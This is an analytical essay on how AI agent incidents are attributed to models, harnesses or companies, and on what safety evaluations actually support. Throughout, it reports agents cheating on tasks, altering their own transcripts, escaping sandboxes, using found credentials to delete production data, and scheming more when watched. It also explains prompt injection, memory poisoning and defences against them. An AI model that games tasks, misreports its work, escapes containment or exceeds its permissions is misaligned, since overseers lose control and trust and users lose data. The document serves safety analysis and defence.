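OpenAI's technical report attributes actions to a different actor in each chapter. In the security chapter, "agent collectives" find weaknesses and share them. In the alignment chapter, "models" cheat and persist. In the plan of action, OpenAI is tightening its controls.

OpenAI's remedies address nearly every possible cause of the attack. The company is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, and it now monitors the reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

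In their report, Wijk and colleagues nearly always write about "agents" or "the board". They rarely describe OpenAI as a cause, but this reflects the questions they had agreed to answer, not a finding that the company mattered less.

Even the name used for the main model can imply an attribution. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "internal-only research model", which emphasises that customers never had access to it. Wijk and colleagues use another of OpenAI's terms, "highly-persistent internal model", which offers persistence as part of the explanation. The blog post uses the neutral name "IM1".

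The reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI's blog post gives both motives. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not have stopped an agent that already had its flag.

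Many of these accounts are compatible because they answer different contrastive questions.

| What the explanation names | Question it answers | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | Why did its agents join more often than Sol's, if they did? | Both models with the same tasks, budgets and prompts |
| Unsolved tasks | Why did agents with these tasks reach the board more often than others? | The same model after equal amounts of work on solved and unsolved tasks |
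| Harness and system prompt | Why did this happen in a test rather than in a product? | One model, with the harness and the prompt changed separately |
| Message board | Why did hundreds of agents turn to Hugging Face on 11 July and not the day before? | The same agents with and without access to each other's messages |
| OpenAI's decisions | Why was the behaviour still possible in July, after the signs in May and June? | A record of who knew what, and who could have stopped the tests |

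OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." It may not have expected the combination, but by its own account none of the three was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

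OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it writes that they "should have". The second wording concedes that the company fell short of what it ought to have done, not just that it missed an opportunity. That concession may interest the attorney general of Alabama, whose office, Axios reports, has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident.

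## What each attribution does to a threat model

A threat model is written before anything goes wrong and describes how harm could come about. It states the source of the harm, the path from the source to the damage, the assets at risk and the defences along the way. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), for example, the source is a user with no special privileges. The path is the messages this user sends to an agent with long-term memory. The assets are the memory and the answers that other users later receive.

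When defenders name the source of a threat, they attribute the harm in advance, and that determines where they look. Suppose the firm in the invented case had written a threat model before its agent dropped the customer tables. If it had named the model as the source, it would have compared models and perhaps bought a more cautious one. If it had named the agent system, it would have examined the compaction routine and the exposed password. If it had named its own staff, it would have asked who could put a production password in a configuration file.

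Defenders who examine only one part of an agent will often find a real fault there, which makes it hard to notice that they have missed others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorts the weaknesses that let outsiders corrupt an agent's memory into those of the model, the prompt and the system's architecture. The model's weakness is that it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell where each part came from. A team that began with the model would find this weakness but might never ask why the system copies text from web pages into memory.

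It helps to identify what someone would have to copy or leave in place for the same threat to appear again.

### Threats that travel with the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them after an open release, can run them without the product's filters and train away the refusals. The useful defences are therefore those applied before anyone copies the weights, which include filtering the training data, securing the servers and deciding carefully what to release. A threat model that named only the agent system would mostly list defences that no longer apply once someone has a copy of the weights.

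Models are reused in new harnesses more often than they are stolen. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. In the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of the tasks that tested only competence, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. That difference came from the models, since the harness was the same.

A safety ranking from one harness may not hold in another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that the models' rankings could change substantially between harnesses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside five harnesses. An automated attack that kept rewording harmful requests succeeded on 2% of them against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran in a harness. For GPT-5.6 Luna,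 the rate rose from 10% to between 28% and 66%. In these two cases, the model's ability to help with a harmful request carried over to the harness better than its tendency to refuse. Other combinations of model and harness showed no increase, or a decrease.

### Threats that need a combination

Some threats appear only when individually harmless parts are combined. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies agents that have memory that lasts across sessions, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that sends data out. With all three, text from a stranger's email could enter the agent's memory in one session and cause the agent to send out private data in another. Each part has a legitimate use in an email assistant, so inspecting them one by one would reveal no fault.

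*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the number of ways to attack an agent grows with the product of its added parts, not their sum. An agent that reads from four untrusted sources and has three tools that send data out has 12 routes from a source to one of those tools. Adding a fourth such tool creates four more routes.

Excessive permissions are a simpler case. Training and prompts influence which commands a model writes, but a tool runs with whatever permissions its credentials give it. A more cautious model may issue fewer destructive commands, but each one can do just as much damage.

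Injected instructions also depend on both the model and the harness to cause harm. An agent reads a web page, email or document as part of its task, and the text contains an instruction that the user never gave. The attacker has not changed the weights, the system prompt or the user's request. The danger is that the model may follow the instruction and the harness will then carry out the resulting command.

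### Asking what caused a tool call

Many defences inspect outside text for signs of an attack, but they can miss an instruction worded like a routine office procedure. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the problem as causal attribution, based on whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the outside text had supplied only information and no instructions.

Let c be the full context, let c⁰ be the same context with the outside text stripped of its power to direct the agent, and let a be a proposed tool call. The effect of the outside text on the call is then

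log π_θ(a | c) − log π_θ(a | c⁰)

If the call has a probability of 90% with the original text and 85% with the stripped text, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.06, and the user's request largely explains the call. If the second probability is 1%, the difference is 4.5, and the outside text is the main cause.

Nobody can strip text perfectly, and many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison before each tool call:

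1. A separate language model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, and commands into reports such as "The text states that the report should be sent."
2. The agent's own model runs again on the rewritten text, with the same request from the user and the same record of earlier actions.
3. If this second run produces the same call, the harness executes it. A language model judges near matches. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

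Keeping the earlier actions the same helps meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. If the second run started from the beginning, it might differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the outside text.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out about a third of the injected tasks under the two best-disguised attacks. With AttriGuard, the success rate of all four standard attacks was 0%, but runs took almost three times as long.

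AttriGuard was also tested against simulated attackers who knew how it worked and could make 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. They succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Against three other defences on Gemini, they succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website, which it might have done anyway to help the user.

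He and colleagues excluded cases in which the user hands control to outside text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The outside text is supposed to cause the action in those cases, so finding that it did doesn't help identify an attack. More generally, knowing what caused an action doesn't establish who authorised it. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the lookup influences the payment, but the user chose the recipient.

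*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested AttriGuard on 24 constructed cases that separate the two questions. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the calls the user had authorised and 36.3% of matching unauthorised calls, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason it didn't block more of the unauthorised calls is that it passes calls identical to those in the second run without further review, and the unauthorised calls passed this way more often.

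AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

Even when AttriGuard correctly identifies outside text as the cause, the choice of model may also have made a difference. The test runs the same model on two texts, so it cannot show whether another model would have ignored the instruction.

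An injected instruction can also outlast the session if the agent saves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a complaint-handling agent that stores a false note saying certain refunds need no review. The note then affects every later complaint of that kind. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as making a memory carry authority that its source never had. It proposes checking the source before the agent treats the memory as permission. A cautious model might treat the note as doubtful, but it cannot check the note's source if the harness never recorded it.

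### Threats that come from numbers

Other threats come from running many agents. Instances of one model tend to share its errors, and different models can share errors too. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A check that flags disagreements between two models would therefore miss about 60% of the cases in which both are wrong, so using a second company's model as a reviewer may help less than a buyer expects.

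Discussion can make this worse, because models tend to move towards the apparent majority. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. That preserves whatever independence the agents have, though it cannot remove a blind spot they all share.

Agents can also pool discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did before the July 2026 attack. Testing one agent at a time would miss this threat, because no single agent needs to find every step. Defenders have to consider how many agents are running and what they can all read and write, including stores that nobody meant for communication.

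### Two errors

Each threat in the table has a tempting attribution that leads defenders away from a useful defence.

| Threat | Carrier | Wrong attribution | Missed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or open release | Weights | Only the original product | Protect the weights, and filter dangerous material from training data |
| Reuse in a new harness | Weights | Only the old harness | Test the model and add safeguards in each new product |
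| Injected instructions | Model, outside text and tools together | Only the model | Check what caused each tool call, and limit the tools |
| Excessive permissions | Credentials | Only the model | Narrow the permissions, and make deletion reversible |
| Corrupted memory | Stored notes | Only the model | Record sources, and remove false notes |
| Shared errors | Similar weights or training | One faulty instance | Use checks that don't rely on similar models |
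| Pooled discoveries | Many instances with a shared channel | One rogue agent | Restrict the channel, and monitor the group |

Blaming only the model can leave dangerous permissions in place, as the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 shows. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane expected AI companies to reply that PocketOS should have used a better model, and pointed out that it was already using Anthropic's flagship. While working in a test environment, the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete production data. Another model might have been less likely to use the token, but replacing Claude would have left it, with the same powers, for the next agent to find.

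Crane did not make this mistake. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token gave more access than the work required, although Crane denies that Railway offered narrower tokens. Railway later recovered the data and changed its interface to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, which protects them whichever model their agents use.

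*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary company that blames only the model. Its agents keep putting customer numbers into reports for the board because a false policy document in their shared memory requires it. The company retrains the model and the violations stop, but they return one reporting cycle later because the document is still in the shared memory.

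To see how easily investigators could make this error, the researchers tested three existing methods for diagnosing failures from logs on 64 failures that such documents had caused in their experiments. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another was right in half the cases, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Changing the model would not have been a reliable remedy, since the documents affected all five models tested. Removing memory entries one at a time and rerunning the agents worked better. This identified the responsible document in 21 of the 24 cases where the failure could be reproduced, with no false alarms in 14 harmless cases.

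The opposite error is to blame only the system and fix it, while leaving the same model available elsewhere without the fix. A case from January 2026 comes close, though it involved an image generator rather than an agent. Grok, xAI's assistant, had caused an outcry by generating images of women and children undressed. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered it to everyone. X then announced that it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal. Matthews (2026) noted in the Washington Times that the announcement did not mention Grok's separate website.

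AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) sampled 20,000 images from Grok's account on X around the new year and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%. But people could still generate far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X. These reports do not establish that both products ran the same weights, and the website was already in use before the changes on X. Still, anyone who measured only X would have thought the problem was nearly solved. A company that adds a safeguard to one product should therefore check every other product that gives access to the model.

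## What evaluations and safety claims must name

The measurements of Grok's account on X supported a claim only about Grok on X, not about Grok in general. Similarly, evaluators of agents claim too much when they test a model in one set-up and report the result as a fact about the model. However, one set-up is sometimes enough to show that a model can do something, which takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe.

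### One success or every setting

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A poor harness is an unfavourable condition, so the claim "This model can reproduce published papers" is true if the model reliably does so in at least one harness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states this condition explicitly when it says that, "with the right tools and access", the model Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. Failures in a worse harness would not refute that claim.

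Claims about safety work the other way. Let θ be the model, R the rest of the agent system, e the environment, and p(θ, R, e) the probability that one run causes a stated harm. For some small acceptable risk ε:

- "the model can cause the harm" means that p is well above zero for some R and some e;
- "the model is safe" means that p ≤ ε for every R and every e;
- "this system is safe" means that p ≤ ε for one particular R and every e that the system will meet in use.

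No finite set of tests establishes the claim about every R, because someone can always build another harness. Taken literally, the claim is false of every model, since a programmer could write a harness that drops a database whenever the model says "hello". The model would be no more to blame than Lewis's styrofoam dish. People who call a model safe must therefore have a narrower set of harnesses in mind, such as those that a competent firm would build, or those that an attacker could build after stealing the weights. They should say which, since a model that is safe in the first set may be dangerous in the second. They also need a reason to think that the harnesses they did not test resemble those they did. One such reason could be that the model lacks some knowledge the harm requires.

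"The model cannot do X" has the same form as "the model is safe", because it too covers every harness.

The claim about one system is easier to test because R is fixed. It still relies on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call situation-generalization, the assumption that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to the other relevant ones. A firm can make this assumption more plausible by drawing test cases from the jobs its agent does. The firm also has to accept some statistical uncertainty, since even 3,000 clean runs rule out only rates above about one in a thousand.

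### Which inferences hold

| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe in all systems of a stated kind | This system, which is of that kind, is safe | Yes |
| This system is safe | The model is safe | No, because something outside the model may be preventing the harm |
| This system caused the harm | The model can cause the harm in some system | Yes, unless the rest of the system did all the work |
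| The model can cause the harm | This system can cause it | No, because it may lack the tools or permissions |
| This system is safe | It will be safe with a better model | No |
| This system is safe | A thousand copies of it are safe together | No, because the copies may pool what they find |
| This system is safe | It will be safe with one more safeguard | Usually |

A more capable replacement model may test limits that its predecessor respected. In an account of models that work for long periods, OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. The same sandbox, if it had a security hole, could therefore have passed every test with the earlier models and failed with the newer one.

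Adding a safeguard usually helps, but it can also change the model's input. In Hopman and colleagues' experiments, telling an agent that the user would check its spreadsheet sometimes made scheming more common.

This matters for an inference that Anthropic drew in June 2026, when it released one model as Claude Mythos 5 and, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and concluded that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar", since they are "the same underlying model". The inference is sound for requests that the extra safeguards leave alone, but less clear for the rest. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Three models can therefore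 answer under the name Fable 5.2, and a test of Mythos 5.2 covers only one of them.

A claim about a system may no longer hold when any part changes, so developers need a rule for when to test again. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a safety report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. For its most capable models, it also considers an update at least every six months. But a firm may have to repeat the test to find out whether an integration has increased risk, and therefore whether the rule applies. Few people would have guessed that a file-editing tool could make Gemini 3 Pro scheme so much more often.

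### Four test designs

| Claim | Suitable test | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at these tasks | One locked harness for every model | Making the harness work with every model | The order may change in another harness |
| This much of the difference comes from the model | A factorial test | Every added harness multiplies the runs | Harnesses outside the test |
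| The model cannot do this dangerous thing | The strongest available harness, with safeguards off | A search with no natural end | A better harness that nobody tried |
| This product is safe to deploy | The deployed configuration, with its real permissions and safeguards | Many runs, repeated after each change | Rare failures, and models that recognise a test |

Testing models in one locked harness is the easiest way to rank them. Zhang and colleagues accept this method as valid but warn that the ranking holds only for that harness, whose design may suit some models better than others. In their experiment, each of the three models came first in one harness, so locking any one harness would have produced a ranking that results from another contradicted.

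A factorial test reveals such reversals, and Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to publish how many they find, along with the variances. But running ten models twice on each of 100 tasks takes 2,000 runs in one harness and 10,000 in five. Interactions are especially hard to measure because each is a difference between two differences. In a test with two models and two harnesses, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an equally large average difference between the models.

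When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators should give the model every advantage, since a real attacker would. Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2 may not have done this. Teams of experts used the model to work on difficult scenarios, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" in the system card, its published report on the model's tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). If awkward tools lowered the scores, the scores are weaker evidence that the model could not have helped more. Mowshowitz still agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk.

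A test that gives the model every advantage is weak evidence of how often harm will occur in a product. When AISI tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the internet connection was on and the safeguards used in general releases were off. The 95% interval for the rate in that configuration is about 11% to 35%. These figures are not even a rough estimate of the rate for an ordinary customer of Fable 5, whose safeguards are on and whose task is probably not hacking.

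Testing the deployed configuration avoids this problem, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Even if the evaluator copies the product's harness, permissions and safeguards exactly, the test doesn't reproduce the context of real use if the model can tell from the task that no real person is waiting for the result.

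### What Claude Mythos 5.2's sandbox results support

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that the model had a lower tendency to escape "in controlled tests". The headline doesn't mention the tests or define an escape, and the numbers depend heavily on that definition.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the evaluation Anthropic uses. An agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a news report on the test, adds that it has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a login credential or an imitation internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask or allow the agent to leave the sandbox.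 The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products, and a second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one.

Anthropic counts three things: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this was allowed. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Pogorelec gives the system card's figures for using what is there.

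| What the agent did | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached or tried to reach outside | At least 39% | Between 21% and 32% |
| Used files or credentials from outside | 39% | 3.1% |
| Used them without a reasonable belief that this was allowed | 25.8% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The "at least 39%" is an inference. An agent cannot use something outside the sandbox without reaching it, so the first rate must be no lower than the second, provided that the system card and the later report used similar scenarios. If they did, use of outside files fell by 92% between the two models, while reaching outside may have fallen by less than a fifth. "Fewer Sandbox Escapes" is true on either measure, but a reader who pictures agents staying inside their sandboxes has been misled. A more accurate version would be:

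Anthropic tested Claude models on routine software tasks with bait placed nearby. The models ran without product safeguards and had permission to work only inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of the scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

A complete version would also give the model snapshot, the name and version of the harness, its tools and the number of runs. A firm reading it could see where its own case differs, for instance if its sandbox is sound or its agent can reach the open internet.

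Both rates describe a model in a test system, so the drop is reasonable evidence that the new weights behave better in similar systems. Anthropic is not sure why, but 杨 reports that the company suspects the cause is training data and practice environments that taught the models to respect boundaries.

Anthropic then changed the rest of the system. A system prompt that described the sandbox and its rules, and told agents to stop and report when their access was insufficient, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures, five of the models tested never used outside resources without a reasonable belief that this was allowed, and Mythos 5 used them without such a belief in 0.1% of scenarios. Mythos 5 with these protections therefore did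 better than the newer Mythos 5.2 without them.

Zero cases in 1,700 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.18%. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is larger. Anthropic warns that these rates are not probabilities for real use and that the measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox.

### What a safety case is about

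A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, and is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

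The subject of such a case is a training run, which includes a model whose weights are still changing. This choice is sensible because the damage OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 happened during testing, not in a product. But a case for a training run provides little evidence about the finished model that customers use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The weights may be the same before and after a review, but the safety claim needs different evidence at each stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. For internal deployment it adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and for external deployment it adds protection against misuse.

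Several of the November claims are about the system around the model. One, about the environment, is that frontier training now has no live internet access. OpenAI supports this claim by having its strongest models continually test the containment. These tests are good evidence about attacks those models can find, but weaker evidence about the next model, as OpenAI's own persistent model illustrated.

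Another claim is that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A timed drill could establish this for every kind of job OpenAI runs, but not that a halt prevents harm. An agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds, and the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem and ordered the halt. A safety case that relied on the halt would also need figures for how long it takes to notice a problem and how much damage an agent could do before the halt took effect.

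### Smaller print

Developers sometimes narrow their safety claims after publishing them. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and added a list of changes three days later. One change clarified that Anthropic's adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Another limited some statements, which readers could have taken to cover all future alignment risks, to risks from failures like those already seen in that model. Both changes corrected the stated scope of the existing evidence, and neither involved new evidence.

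The unit of a rate can be as important as its subject. In an assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single reply, and a long task may take hundreds. If a task takes 200 replies and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an action, the chance for the whole task is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

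The true figure could be much lower, since the rate was below 0.01% and bad replies may cluster in a few runs. But a firm that buys completed tasks would want the rate per task.

Outside evaluators tend to specify more carefully what they evaluated, perhaps because they depend on the access a company gives them. METR (2026) describes its findings on Mythos 5.2 as observations of one early snapshot on 23 September, made through the developer interface and with some information from Anthropic. The findings cover only capabilities relevant to AI research. METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These details let readers see that the version Anthropic released on 9 November may differ from the one METR evaluated.

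### What to log

Tests concern what an agent tends to do. Explaining a single action afterwards requires a record of that run, and an ordinary chat transcript is not enough. In the invented case of the customer tables, the transcript might show "carry on" followed by a destructive command, and an investigator would have no way to tell that the model had never seen the ban. A useful log would hold:

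- the exact model version, with the sampler's settings and random seed;
- the full context behind each reply, including the system prompt and tool descriptions;
- the text before and after each compaction, and the model that wrote the summary;
- each tool call as the model wrote it and as the harness ran it, with the credential it used and the person or program that approved it;
- the source of every stored memory;
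- the versions of the harness and safeguards, and anything a safeguard blocked or rewrote;
- the other runs that could read or write the same files.

With the context and the model version, investigators can run the model again and estimate how likely the command was. They can then change one sentence of the context and estimate it again. This is possible only if they still have the model, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have it.

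A harness can save space when logging every context by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each context. Otherwise, if an agent takes 500 turns, each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the harness sends the whole history every time, the stored contexts add up to about 125 million tokens, although the history itself is only 500,000. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because a complete log also contains passwords and customers' data. The agent also must not be able to write to the log, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts.

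The log should also record what happened on the network, not only the settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A log of only the intended settings would have been wrong in all four cases.

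Anthropic had to search for these cases afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no further cases of similar severity. A record of each run's actual connections would have made the first search much smaller and more reliable.

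### Finding the responsible step

Even with a log, people are slow to find the step that mattered in a long run. Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether language models could find it. The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Some methods did worse than guessing. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

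Those results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can probably read logs better. But the diagnostic methods that Ahad and colleagues tested in 2026 did poorly, which suggests that reading a log is still unreliable on its own. It is easy to write a plausible explanation of a log, but hard to tell from it whether a correction would have changed the outcome, because the corrected run never happened.

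*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead, and does not require that something failed. In one example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund because its memory contains high ratings for earlier refunds. The customer is happy and no error appears in the log.

Their method splits the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a message, a tool result or a memory. It reveals them to the model one at a time and measures how much each raises the log probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

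gᵢ = log π_θ(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log π_θ(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that in the invented case the destructive command has a probability of 0.01% before the summary, 5% after it and 60% after the message "carry on". The natural log of the probability rises by about 6.2 with the summary and 2.5 with the message, so the method points to the summary.

The next stage scores each sentence s in an important component by adding two quantities. One is how far the log probability falls when s is removed from the context C. The other is the log probability given s alone, minus the log probability given C. The terms for the full context cancel, which leaves

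score(s) = log π_θ(a | s) − log π_θ(a | C without s)

This score can rank sentences wrongly when they work in combination. Suppose again that the command has a probability of 60% in the full context. Removing one sentence lowers the probability to 1%, and keeping only that sentence lowers it to 0.01%, so its score is −4.6. Removing a second sentence changes nothing, and keeping only that one lowers the probability to 1%, so its score is −4.1. The second sentence ranks higher, although removing it has no effect. Reporting the two quantities separately would avoid this.

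Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs they had constructed, all with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in one harness. In one run, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message, in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and made money from it. Such cases show that the method can find a sensible cause, but eight are too few to show how often it does. The method also needs probabilities that many companies withhold and, like AttriGuard, cannot show what another model would have done.

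A method that scores the text in a log cannot score a ban that compaction deleted, and it may instead pick out whichever sentence in the summary mentions the remaining tables. Removing entries one at a time and rerunning the agent worked well for Ahad and colleagues' false documents, but it cannot test the effect of text that is already missing. To test an omission, an investigator has to restore the missing sentence and see whether the command becomes less likely, which is possible only if the harness kept the deleted text.
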